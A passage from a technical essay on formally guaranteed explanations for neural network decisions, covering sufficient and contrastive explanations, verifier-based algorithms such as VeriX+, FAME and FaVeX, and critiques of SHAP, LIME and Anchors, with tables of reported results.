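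Some of the explanations contain pixels that a person would not have picked, such as the scattered background pixels included alongside the strokes in explanations for digits. In one image of a 1, the counterfactuals show which background pixels rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2, so this network's decision depends on blank pixels as well as inked ones.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, using a 27 × 54 pixel image from a camera on the wing. Because the output is a number, VeriX requires only that it stay within a tolerance δ. The explanations contained the painted lines, as expected, but in some images they also contained a patch at the bottom middle with no line in it. The researchers infer that the network has to detect where the centreline is missing, but the proof shows only that the estimate stays within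 tolerance when the pixels in the explanation are held fixed and the others change by up to 5%.

### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

Unlike the explanation itself, the counterfactuals in VeriX show what would have to change for the output to be different. A set Y of features is contrastive if D contains an input x′ that agrees with x on every feature outside Y but has F(x′) ≠ F(x). A contrastive explanation is usually defined as a minimal contrastive set. At (1,1,0), with the whole range allowed, {x1} and {x2} are contrastive explanations, but {x3} is not contrastive because raising x3 only increases the margin for A.

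By the two definitions, Y is contrastive exactly when the features outside Y are not a sufficient set. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) showed that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Either type of explanation can therefore be computed from the other.

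They derive it from a result Raymond Reiter proved in 1987 about diagnosing faulty systems. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) directly proves a version for inputs with some values missing. For complete inputs, a direct proof is short and uses two facts.

*A sufficient set S hits every contrastive set Y.* Suppose S and Y had no feature in common. Since Y is contrastive, some x′ in D differs from x only on features in Y and has a different output. But x′ then agrees with x on all of S, and S is sufficient, so x′ must have the same output as x, which is a contradiction.

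*A set S that hits every contrastive explanation is sufficient.* Suppose S were not sufficient. Then some x′ in D agrees with x on S and has a different output, so the features outside S form a contrastive set. This set contains a minimal contrastive set, which is a contrastive explanation that S does not hit, a contradiction.

The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Likewise, a set Y is contrastive exactly when it shares a feature with every sufficient set. If Y is disjoint from some sufficient set, changing Y leaves that set fixed, so the output cannot change. Conversely, if Y is not contrastive, the features outside Y form a sufficient set that is disjoint from Y.

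At (1,1,0) the contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2}. A set that hits both must contain x1 and x2, so the only minimal sufficient explanation is {x1, x2}, as the deletion algorithm found. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit {x1, x2} are {x1} and {x2}, which are the contrastive explanations. At (1,1,1) no single change alters the output, and the contrastive explanations are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. The minimal sets that hit both are {x3} and {x1, x2}, the two minimal sufficient explanations found earlier. With more than two classes, the theorem applies to contrastive explanations that allow any other output, but not to those that require one particular class.

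The theorem also gives a way to find minimum explanations, which Ignatiev and colleagues had already used in their 2018 paper. The algorithm collects contrastive sets and repeatedly tests the smallest set that hits all those found so far. At (1,1,1) a run might go like this:

1. No contrastive sets are known, so the algorithm tests the empty set. The verifier returns (0,0,0), which differs from the input in all three features, so {x1, x2, x3} is contrastive.
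2. The algorithm tests {x1}. The verifier returns (1,0,0), so {x2, x3} is contrastive.
3. The algorithm tests {x2}. The verifier returns (0,1,0), so {x1, x3} is contrastive.
4. The smallest set that hits all three is {x3}. The verifier returns "proved", and the algorithm stops.

The answer, {x3}, is a minimum explanation because every sufficient set includes a feature from each contrastive set collected, and no smaller set does. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, note that this method is often faster than searching for a minimum explanation directly. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas a minimal explanation needs one query per feature.

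In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues measured the difference on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, using twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. Each method had 30 minutes to explain every example in a dataset. The averages below come from the faster of their two solvers.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal: size, time | Minimum: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 9 | 7.8, 0.15 s | 7.7, 0.29 s |
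| Cleve | 13 | 8.6, 0.32 s | 7.9, 5.14 s |
| Voting records | 16 | 4.6, 0.13 s | 3.5, 0.25 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4, 0.06 s | 9.4, 2.89 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.3, 0.85 s | did not finish |

The researchers finished computing minimal explanations on all twelve datasets, but minimum ones on only nine. On those nine, a minimal explanation contained about 58% of the features on average and a minimum one about 53%. For the digit images, they could not compute even one minimum explanation within an hour. They conclude that minimal explanations are the better choice in practice, and these results support that conclusion.

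### How the perturbation domain changes the answer

So far the free features in the example network could take any value between 0 and 1. With a smaller domain fewer features need fixing. The previous section proved that the output is A everywhere within 0.1 of (1,1,0), so at that radius the empty set is a sufficient explanation. The full picture at (1,1,0) is as follows:

| Radius | Minimal sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
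|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | the empty set | none |
| from 0.25 to just below 0.5 | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| 0.5 and above | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |

In the middle row, lowering x1 or x2 alone by less than 0.5 leaves the margin positive, but lowering both by 0.25 or more can bring it to zero or below. Holding one of them fixed is therefore enough.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) connects explanations to adversarial robustness in general. If an adversarial example exists within distance ε, so does a contrastive explanation. Otherwise the network is locally robust, and the empty set of features guarantees the decision. The hitting-set theorem holds for any radius, and the proof above covers this case because it makes no assumption about D.

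The same thing happens on real images. When Wu and colleagues explained one handwritten 0 at several radii, the explanation shrank as the radius fell from 100% to 5% of the pixel range, and at 1% it was empty. They acknowledge that choosing a radius is not straightforward and suggest letting the user choose from a colour map that shows the radius at which each pixel becomes irrelevant.

Shih and colleagues, like Ignatiev and colleagues, let free features take any value. This is natural for votes or exam results, where every combination could occur. For images, the explanation must then hold even when the free pixels are arbitrary noise, which tends to make the explanation very large. Bassan and colleagues describe the bounded version as more feasible.

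Explanations that cover only nearby inputs give a weaker guarantee, which matters for backdoors. Within 0.6 of (0,0,0), the example network is robust and the empty set is a correct explanation, so a user might conclude that no single feature matters much. Over the whole input range, which includes the trigger, the minimal explanations at (0,0,0) are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, both of which contain x3.

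### When one decision has many explanations

A decision often has several minimal explanations. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a US Congressman's party from 16 votes. For one correctly classified Republican, they found 30 minimal explanations, and the two smallest contained nine votes each. In their 2020 study, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for each input in six datasets, using ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. The average number of sufficient explanations per input ranged from 1.8 on a lending dataset to 59.2 on a German credit dataset.

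Each of these explanations is correct, but a user who sees only one can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the admissions classifier rejects an applicant who lacks all four qualifications. One minimal explanation is the failed exam and the poor grades. The applicant might reasonably retake the exam and improve the grades, but the classifier would still reject them, because the lack of work experience together with the earlier application also guarantees rejection. There are five minimal explanations, each with two features, and no feature belongs to all five. Asking for a minimum explanation doesn't narrow the choice, since all five are minimum. A contrastive explanation would have been more useful, because it would have shown that gaining work experience and good grades changes the decision.

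A single explanation can also miss a backdoor. At (1,1,1) in the example network, output A has two minimal explanations. One, {x1, x2}, looks innocent, but the other, {x3}, is the trigger from the previous section. An algorithm that tries removing x3 first will never report {x3}.

The most direct remedy is to compute more explanations, as Ignatiev and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the 2020 experiments, listing them all took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per input on five of the six datasets. On German credit it took an average of 17 seconds and about 750 solver calls, even though the model had only 50 shallow trees per class. Listing them all is infeasible for the digit images, where a single minimal explanation took nearly a minute and the researchers expected "myriads" of them.

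Finding only the features that belong to every sufficient explanation takes much less computation. By the hitting-set theorem, these are exactly the features that can alter the decision when changed alone. A verifier can test for them with one query per feature, and the order of the queries does not affect the result. At (1,1,0) the test returns x1 and x2. At (1,1,1) it returns no features, so the user at least learns that no feature is indispensable and that any single explanation is one of several.

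Another option is to choose among the explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues suggested letting users state preferences, for instance by weighting features differently. Wu and colleagues, following an anonymous reviewer, propose size as a rough proxy for how much to trust an explanation, because the smaller ones from VeriX looked more sensible. I would treat size as a guide to readability only, because the guarantee is equally strong for every sufficient explanation at the same radius.

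*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) studies how much explanations can differ, for logical formulas rather than neural networks. It examines how hard it is to decide whether some element occurs in one explanation but not in all of them, and whether two explanations exist that differ in at least k elements. The second problem is NP-hard even for formulas built from simple implications, so finding a small but varied selection of explanations for a user may itself be hard.

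*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) argues that explanations may also be too large for human decision makers to take in. Even VeriX's digit explanations, as noted above, contain about 180 pixels. The 2022 paper also argues that computing the smallest explanations is not a realistic solution, and proposes relaxing the guarantee so that fixing the chosen features preserves the decision with high probability instead of always. This allows shorter explanations but permits exceptions, which could include a rare trigger.

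## Computing guaranteed explanations for larger networks

Computing a guarantee without exceptions is slow. The deletion algorithm calls the verifier once per feature, and the calls must run in sequence because each one depends on which features are already free. A 32 × 32 pixel image therefore needs 1,024 calls, each of which can take exponential time in the worst case.

Running the calls in parallel can give wrong explanations. At (1,1,1) in the example network, the margin is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is A. If only x1 is free, the margin never falls below 0.5, which proves that x1 can vary. The same bound holds if only x3 is free. But each proof assumes that the other feature stays at 1. Freeing both features allows (0,1,0), where the margin is −0.5 and the output is B.

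Freeing more features never invalidates a counterexample, so an algorithm can mark any number of features as necessary at once. At (1,1,0), for example, two parallel calls show that x1 and x2 must both stay fixed. It is harder to prove that a whole group of features is irrelevant together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry in its algorithm.

### Binary search and a better order

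*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, which tests half of the features in a single query. If the verifier proves the query, all of those features become free. If not, VeriX+ splits the group in two and tries each part, down to single features. At (1,1,1), with the order x1, x2, x3, one query frees x1 and x2 together and a second shows that x3 has to stay in the explanation. The deletion algorithm needs three queries. Both methods give the same explanation because they use the same feature order.

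The saving depends on how many features are irrelevant. VeriX+ needs only two calls if all the features are irrelevant. If every feature has to stay, it can make about one and a half times as many calls as the deletion algorithm.

VeriX+ also changes the order in which pixels are tried. VeriX ranks them by sensitivity, ignoring the radius of the perturbation domain. VeriX+ varies one pixel at a time within that radius, uses bound propagation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score, and tries the pixels with the highest bounds first. This ranking still does not account for interactions between features. At (1,1,1), freeing any one of the three features lowers the minimum margin to exactly 0.5, so all three tie, and the tie-break determines whether the result is {x3} or the larger {x1, x2}.

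The third change is that VeriX+ checks the most likely rival class first. The verifier has to rule out every rival class, and a query that fails usually fails on the most likely one. The table compares the original VeriX with VeriX+ using all three changes, on fully connected (FC) and convolutional (CNN) networks. The radius was 5% of the pixel range for digits and 1% for the other images.

| Network | VeriX: pixels, time | VeriX+: pixels, time |
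|---|---|---|
| Digits, FC | 186.7, 92 s | 179.5, 28 s |
| Digits, CNN | 105.7, 439 s | 100.8, 42 s |
| Traffic signs, FC | 529.4, 615 s | 333.6, 150 s |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 569.0, 1,898 s | 355.8, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, FC | 588.9, 438 s | 465.8, 239 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, CNN | 664.8, 1,617 s | 553.5, 371 s |

Explanations became 37% smaller for traffic signs but hardly changed for digits. Wu and colleagues speculate that the digit explanations were already close to the minimum size. They also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that can free either half of a group first. With the new order, its explanations were on average less than one pixel smaller than those from binary search, and it took 13–33% longer, so binary search looks like the better default.

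### Explaining a smaller network first

Binary search reduces the number of calls, but each call still runs on the whole network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by finding neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question, such as sigmoid neurons whose outputs are all close to 1. They remove these neurons and replace their effect on the next layer with an interval wide enough to contain it. The smaller, "abstract" network outputs a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score.

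A set of features is sufficient for the abstract network if the lowest score of the predicted class is at least the highest score of every other class. The set is then sufficient for the original network too, because the original scores lie inside the abstract network's ranges. In the example network at (1,1,1), with x1 and x2 free, the first hidden unit takes values in [0, 1]. Replacing the unit with this interval leaves a margin of at least 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a network with one hidden unit instead of two is enough to prove that {x3} is sufficient.

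The ranges can overlap even when the original decision is fixed, so when they do, the algorithm takes a counterexample from the abstract network and runs it through the original one. If the output changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the approximation produced the counterexample, so the algorithm restores some of the removed neurons and repeats the query. In a simplified example from the paper, merging three hidden neurons gives the two classes the ranges 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap. Merging only two of them gives 8–22 and 37–55, and the proof succeeds. The loop can continue until it has restored the whole network, so it ends with the same explanation as the deletion algorithm.

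The method cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds for traffic signs. Traffic signs therefore still took nearly three hours per image. The advantage is larger if the user stops early. After 10,000 seconds, the average traffic-sign explanation had 231 pixels, compared with 502 for the deletion algorithm. However, the baseline did not use binary search, so these results do not show whether the method is faster than VeriX+.

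### Neural additive models

Both methods return minimal explanations. Minimum ones normally need a number of calls that grows exponentially with the number of features, but Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, found an exception. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

g(x) = β + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_n(x_n).

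The model outputs "yes" when g(x) is at least 0. Let d_i be the largest amount by which changing feature i within the radius can lower f_i. Features cannot interact, so for a "yes" output a set S is sufficient exactly when

g(x) ≥ the sum of d_i over all features i outside S.

Freeing the features with the smallest d_i first, and stopping before the sum exceeds g(x), frees as many features as possible. No other group of the same size has a smaller sum, so the features not freed form a minimum explanation.

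Computing d_i exactly can be hard. The algorithm therefore uses verifier calls on each one-input network to narrow d_i to an interval, and stops when the intervals no longer overlap, because the order is then certain. These calls run in parallel. A binary search over the sorted list then finds how many features can be freed, which takes only about log₂(n) calls on the full model.

The example network is not additive, because x1 and x2 share a hidden unit. At (1,1,1), freeing x1 lowers the minimum margin by 1, and so does freeing x2. Freeing both also lowers it by only 1, because the unit cannot fall below zero. An algorithm that added the two reductions would free one feature, calculate that too little margin remained to free the other, and miss the explanation {x3}.

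On a breast cancer dataset, the additive algorithm took 36 seconds and found explanations with 4.0 features on average, while the deletion algorithm with a sensitivity order took 637 seconds and kept 16.3 features. On a credit dataset, the explanations were almost equal in size, at 3.8 features, but the additive algorithm took 133 seconds instead of 408. On the FICO HELOC dataset, the additive algorithm kept 5.6 features instead of 9.5 but took longer, at 318 seconds instead of 250.

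Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples took under 7 seconds per explanation, but only 31% of the credit explanations and 25% of the HELOC ones passed a formal check afterwards. So even when each part of a network takes only one input, guaranteeing an explanation requires proofs. The main limitation is that a developer has to choose this architecture before training. All three datasets are also tables with few features, not images.

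### FAME: freeing a batch of features at once

FAME applies the same kind of addition to ordinary networks. It adds up the effects of features on a linear bound, not on the network itself. Let c be the predicted class. For each rival class i, a bound-propagation method called CROWN computes a linear function that the rival's lead over c never exceeds:

f_i(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ W_i · x′ + w_i for every x′ in the domain.

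Let b_i be the value of the right-hand side at the actual input x. When b_i is negative, −b_i is a budget: the amount by which the bound can rise before it no longer rules out class i. Changing feature j within the radius raises the bound by at most some cost c_ij, which is the size of the feature's weight in W_i times the largest change allowed in the harmful direction. The batch certificate for a set A of features is

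Φ(A) = the maximum over rivals i of (b_i + the sum of c_ij over all j in A).

If Φ(A) ≤ 0, no rival can overtake c, however the features in A vary together, and FAME can free all of them.

For the example network, a linear bound on the margin needs a straight line below each ReLU. ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z both hold for every z. Using the first for hidden unit one and the second for hidden unit two gives m ≥ 2(x3 − 0.5) − 0.5 = 2·x3 − 1.5, so B's lead is at most 1.5 − 2·x3. At (1,1,1) this bound is −0.5, so it can rise by 0.5 before it reaches zero. Freeing x1 and x2 doesn't change the bound, while freeing x3 can raise it by 2. A single bound computation therefore lets x1 and x2 be freed together, which leaves {x3}, the minimum explanation, and avoids freeing x1 and x3 together, as separate proofs would have wrongly done.

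*The knapsack problem.* FAME looks for the largest set A that the certificate allows. With y_j = 1 if feature j goes free and 0 otherwise, the problem is to

maximise the sum of y_j, subject to the sum of c_ij · y_j ≤ −b_i for every rival i.

This is a knapsack problem with one capacity limit per rival class. With a single rival, adding the features that use the least capacity first is optimal. With several, the problem is NP-hard, and FAME uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it computes the share of each rival's capacity that the feature would use, then adds the feature whose largest share is smallest.

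Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the rule with two rival classes whose budgets are 10 and 20. Three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these budgets, so their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%. The rule frees the third feature and then the first, which together use (5, 11). Freeing the second as well would raise the first class's total to 12, over its budget of 10, so that feature stays fixed. In the experiments, the greedy rule was about ten times faster than an exact solver in a single round and left at most about nine more pixels in the explanation.

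Linear bounds over the full box are often too loose. The value b_i can even be positive, in which case the bounds cannot justify freeing any feature. FAME therefore computes the bounds over a smaller, cardinality-limited domain, in which at most m features differ from x. This is sound if A has at most m features, because freeing A then only produces inputs inside that domain. FAME tries every m from 1 up to the number of features left and keeps the largest batch. It then lets the freed features vary along with at most m others, recomputes the bounds, and looks for another batch.

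When no batch remains, FAME tests the leftover features with CROWN. The researchers say the method removes the need to order the features, but this last step still goes through them in some order.

*Exact refinement.* The explanation may still contain irrelevant features that CROWN could not free. For each feature left in it, an adversarial attack varies that feature along with the free ones and searches for an input that changes the output. If the attack succeeds, the feature has to stay, and FAME can record all such features at once. VeriX+ then uses the verifier Marabou to decide whether each of the other features has to stay.

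### What FAME achieved

Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on the digit and traffic-sign networks from the VeriX+ study, at the same radii. Each cell gives the average number of features in an explanation and the time to compute it.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME with exact refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FC | 280.16, 13.87 s | 448.37, 0.35 s | 225.14, 8.78 s | 224.41, 13.72 s |
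| Digits, CNN | 159.78, 56.72 s | 190.29, 0.51 s | 122.09, 5.6 s | 113.53, 33.75 s |
| Traffic signs, FC | 313.42, 56.18 s | 243.18, 0.97 s | 332.74, 5.26 s | 332.66, 9.26 s |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 338.28, 185.03 s | 379.34, 1.35 s | 322.42, 7.42 s | 322.42, 138.12 s |

FAME's best result is on the convolutional traffic-sign network, where it kept 322.42 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ kept 338.28 in 185.03 seconds. FAME was 25 times faster, but its explanation was minimal only for CROWN's bounds, whereas an exact verifier had checked the VeriX+ explanation. With exact refinement, the speedup falls to 1.3 times on this network and disappears on the fully connected digit network.

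The refinement removed no features from the convolutional traffic-sign explanations on average, and fewer than nine from any of the others. This suggests that using CROWN's bounds adds few unnecessary features to explanations for networks this small. Solver timeouts could produce the same pattern, though, because VeriX+ keeps a feature whenever the solver returns "unknown".

On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanation is larger than the baseline's, at about 333 features against 313. The researchers say that when FAME finds no valid batch, it falls back on a binary search with CROWN, which produces larger explanations than Marabou. This does not explain why a single round left only 243 features. Later rounds can only free more features, so on the same images the final explanation should have no more than 243.

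The baseline figures for VeriX+ also differ between studies. Wu and colleagues reported explanations of 179.5 and 100.8 pixels on the two digit networks, while the FAME study measured 280.16 and 159.78. FAME's digit explanations are smaller than the VeriX+ explanations measured in its own study, but larger than those Wu and colleagues reported. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, which makes the reported reductions in size for digits less convincing than the reductions in time.

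These networks are also very small, and the fully connected ones have only two hidden layers of ten units each. A harder test used ResNet-2B, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers, at a radius of 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only 5.53 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds, which recompute the bounds on the limited domain, raised this to 476.38 in about 32 minutes.

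The researchers then report an average of 240.84 freed pixels for the full pipeline, which adds the one-by-one tests. This average is lower even though those tests can only free more pixels. It may come from a different set of images, but the researchers do not say. Depending on which figure is right, a ResNet-2B explanation contains between 53% and 76% of the image, so it is hardly concise, although its guarantee is valid.

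### What loose bounds and timeouts cost

An explanation that is minimal only relative to loose bounds can include unnecessary features. In the example network, ReLU(z) ≥ z is a valid line for the first hidden unit as well as the second. Using it for both gives m ≥ x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 2.5. At (1,1,1) the budget is now 1.5, and freeing x1, x2 or x3 uses 1, 1 or 2 of it. FAME would free x1, leaving 0.5, which is too little to free x2 or x3. Testing x2 separately with the same line doesn't help, because with x3 fixed at 1 the bound is m ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5, which falls to −0.5 when x1 and x2 are both 0. The result is {x2, x3}, although {x3} is sufficient.

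The guarantee still holds because fixing x2 and x3 forces output A. But a user can no longer assume that every feature in the explanation is needed, and there is no counterfactual for x2. The size of the explanation now also depends on the verifier, so one network may have a larger explanation than another only because the verifier's bounds on it are looser.

A complete verifier with a time limit causes the same problem, because the deletion algorithm keeps every feature on which the verifier times out. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead sort features into three groups: invariants, which the verifier proved could be freed; counterfactuals, for which it found an input that changes the output; and unknowns. Their algorithm, FaVeX, keeps varying the unknowns in later queries, which enlarges the set of inputs to search and makes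 counterexamples easier to find.

They demonstrate this on a small breast cancer classifier with nine features. The standard method freed x1 to x5 and x8, found a counterexample for x6, and timed out on x7 and x9, so its explanation was {x6, x7, x9}. When x7 was allowed to keep varying after its timeout, the verifier found counterexamples for x8 and x9. The new explanation has four features instead of three, but only x7 is unknown. However, the standard method had proved x8 irrelevant with x7 fixed, so calling x8 a counterfactual is correct only if x7 may change too.

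To save time, FaVeX switches between processing features in batches and one at a time, and reuses the case splits from earlier queries. De Palma and colleagues applied it to a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, far larger than the networks in the tables above. For one image at a radius of 0.25, the standard explanation covered much of the picture and was less informative than the counterfactual pixels, which formed a small group corresponding to a recognisable change of digit.

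### Training networks to have short explanations

A developer who controls training can make the network easier to explain. In the VeriX+ study, Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one they trained on adversarial examples. The average explanation of a correct decision shrank from 177 to 128 pixels, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.9%. The average sizes exclude images whose explanation is empty because the network is robust throughout the radius. Adversarial training raised the share of such images among the correctly classified ones from 4% to 52%, so the overall improvement is larger than the averages show.

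In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output an explanation along with its prediction. They are partly motivated by a proof that finding a minimum explanation over a perturbation domain is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems widely believed to be harder than NP. For n features, even finding an explanation within a factor of about √n of the minimum size is equally hard in the worst case.

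Their network has a second output with one number between 0 and 1 per feature, and the features whose number reaches a threshold form the explanation S. During training, each input passes through the network twice. The second time, the features in S retain their values and the others receive new ones. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card.

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a changed prediction on the second pass, and L_card penalises large explanations. Without L_card, the network could satisfy the other two terms by always selecting every feature. The weights λ and ξ set the balance between the three terms.

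The strength of the resulting claim depends on how training fills in the other features. If they take fixed baseline values, such as a language model's mask token, one run of the network confirms the explanation, but only for that replacement. Sampling them from a probability distribution supports a claim about most replacements. For sufficiency over a whole perturbation domain, training uses an adversarial attack that fixes S and follows the network's gradient to search for the worst values of the other features. Bassan and colleagues report short, faithful explanations on image and language tasks, using much less computation than methods that explain a network after training.

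However, a failed attack does not prove that an explanation holds, because an inactive ReLU has zero gradient and the attack can miss a unit that only switches on in a small part of the domain. A backdoor trigger could be such a unit. An explanation found this way is guaranteed only once a verifier has checked it with S fixed. This takes one query instead of one per feature, but the query is hard because a short explanation leaves almost all the features free at once.

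## What guaranteed explanations show that importance scores do not

SHAP, LIME and Anchors, the most widely used explanation tools, run the model on a sample of altered inputs and summarise the outputs, without calling a verifier. This makes them fast and lets them work on any model, but they don't establish what the model does on inputs outside the sample.

### What SHAP, LIME and Anchors compute

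SHAP scores features with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff of a set S is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary:

v(S) = E[F(x′) | x′ agrees with x on S].

The score of feature i is the average change in v when i is added to the fixed features, over every order in which the features could be fixed. Calculating it exactly requires v for every subset of features, so the tool usually estimates it. Even an exact score is an average, so a high score does not prove that fixing the feature preserves the decision.

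LIME draws random inputs around the one being explained, runs the model on them and fits a simpler model, usually linear, to the results. The simpler model's weights serve as importance scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reviews the many variants, which change how LIME samples or what kind of simple model it fits. According to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), it is not entirely clear how far from the input the linear model stays accurate. LIME gives no bound on the error at points it did not sample.

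LIME's developers later built Anchors, which returns an if-then rule instead of scores. The rule lists features that, when held at their actual values, keep the model's output the same with high probability on sampled inputs. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, such rules predicted the model's output more accurately than linear LIME did when both applied to the same share of inputs. An anchor has the same form as a sufficient explanation, but it is tested on sampled inputs rather than proved for all of them.

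### How a Shapley value can mislead

The strongest criticism of SHAP concerns the exact scores rather than the estimates. It relies on defining a feature as relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By the hitting-set theorem, a feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to at least one contrastive explanation.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a classifier with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 when x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0. Holding x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this whatever x1 is, and no other minimal explanation exists, so x1 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value, with all 16 inputs equally likely, comes from four cases:

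| Features fixed before x1 | Average output before | Average output after | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| one of x2, x3, x4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two of them | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The score of x1 is therefore ¼ · (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) = 0.172. The same calculation gives −0.120 for each of the other three features, so x1, the irrelevant feature, has the largest absolute score. Fixing x1 at 0 doubles the average because it excludes the eight inputs with x1 = 1, which all give output 0. Those inputs affect the average but do not affect what keeps the output at 0 here.

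*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0. At (1,1), x1 alone fixes the output, so x2 is irrelevant. Yet x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.25. Fixing x1 first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, but fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The same researchers report similar failures in continuous and differentiable models, so the problem is not limited to discrete toy functions.

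How often this happens is less clear. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. Across all the functions, this happened for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked highest for about 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur for functions with any number of variables, but leaves their frequency to future research. Neither result gives a rate for trained neural networks.

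### Replies, and a redefined score

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these values and relevance measure different things, and the example network from the first section supports them. At (1,1,0), with every input equally likely, the exact Shapley values of the margin are 5/12 for x1, 5/12 for x2 and −1/4 for x3. The only minimal explanation is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant to this decision. But its score contains true information that the guaranteed explanation omits, because x3 = 0 keeps the margin a quarter below its average, and raising x3 is the trigger.

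*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers this reply by quoting the claims that made the method popular, including that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives a contribution of 0. The underlying axiom is sound, but it covers only features that never change the average output, whichever other features are fixed. In the four-feature classifier, x1 changes the output at other inputs, such as (0,0,0,1), so the axiom does not require its score to be 0. The usual reading of the scores is therefore wrong, because a large score does not show that a feature matters to the decision in question.

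A more limited use of SHAP does have a proof. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a feature can be safely discarded if its SHAP value is zero at every point of an extended set of inputs, in which each feature ranges independently over its possible values. A SHAP value of zero at just one input, as in the two-feature model, does not justify discarding the feature.

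The critics' remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff, so that v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient explanation and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit when fixing it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares to measuring power in a vote. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the four-feature classifier, x1 scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. In the example network at (1,1,1), x3 scores 2/3, and x1 and x2 score 1/6 each. The trigger feature, x3, therefore ranks first, whereas the deletion algorithm can miss it by returning {x1, x2}.

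The exact scores are hard to compute because each value of v needs a verification query. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so any score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others is also hard to compute. The tool nuSHAP estimates the redefined scores by sampling orders of features. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. This weakens the guarantee considerably for images, because few sampled images agree with the input on more than a handful of pixels, so small sets pass the test easily.

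Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. Their summary, "essentially no correlation", fits the digits result but not the iris one. The comparison shows that the two rankings can differ, but not which is more useful.

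### Testing heuristic explanations with a verifier

A solver can check with a single query whether an anchor is a sufficient explanation. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied this test to Anchors and LIME, treating the features LIME selected as its explanation. The table gives the share of explanations the solver refuted.

| Dataset | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
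| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Compas (reoffending risk) | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% |

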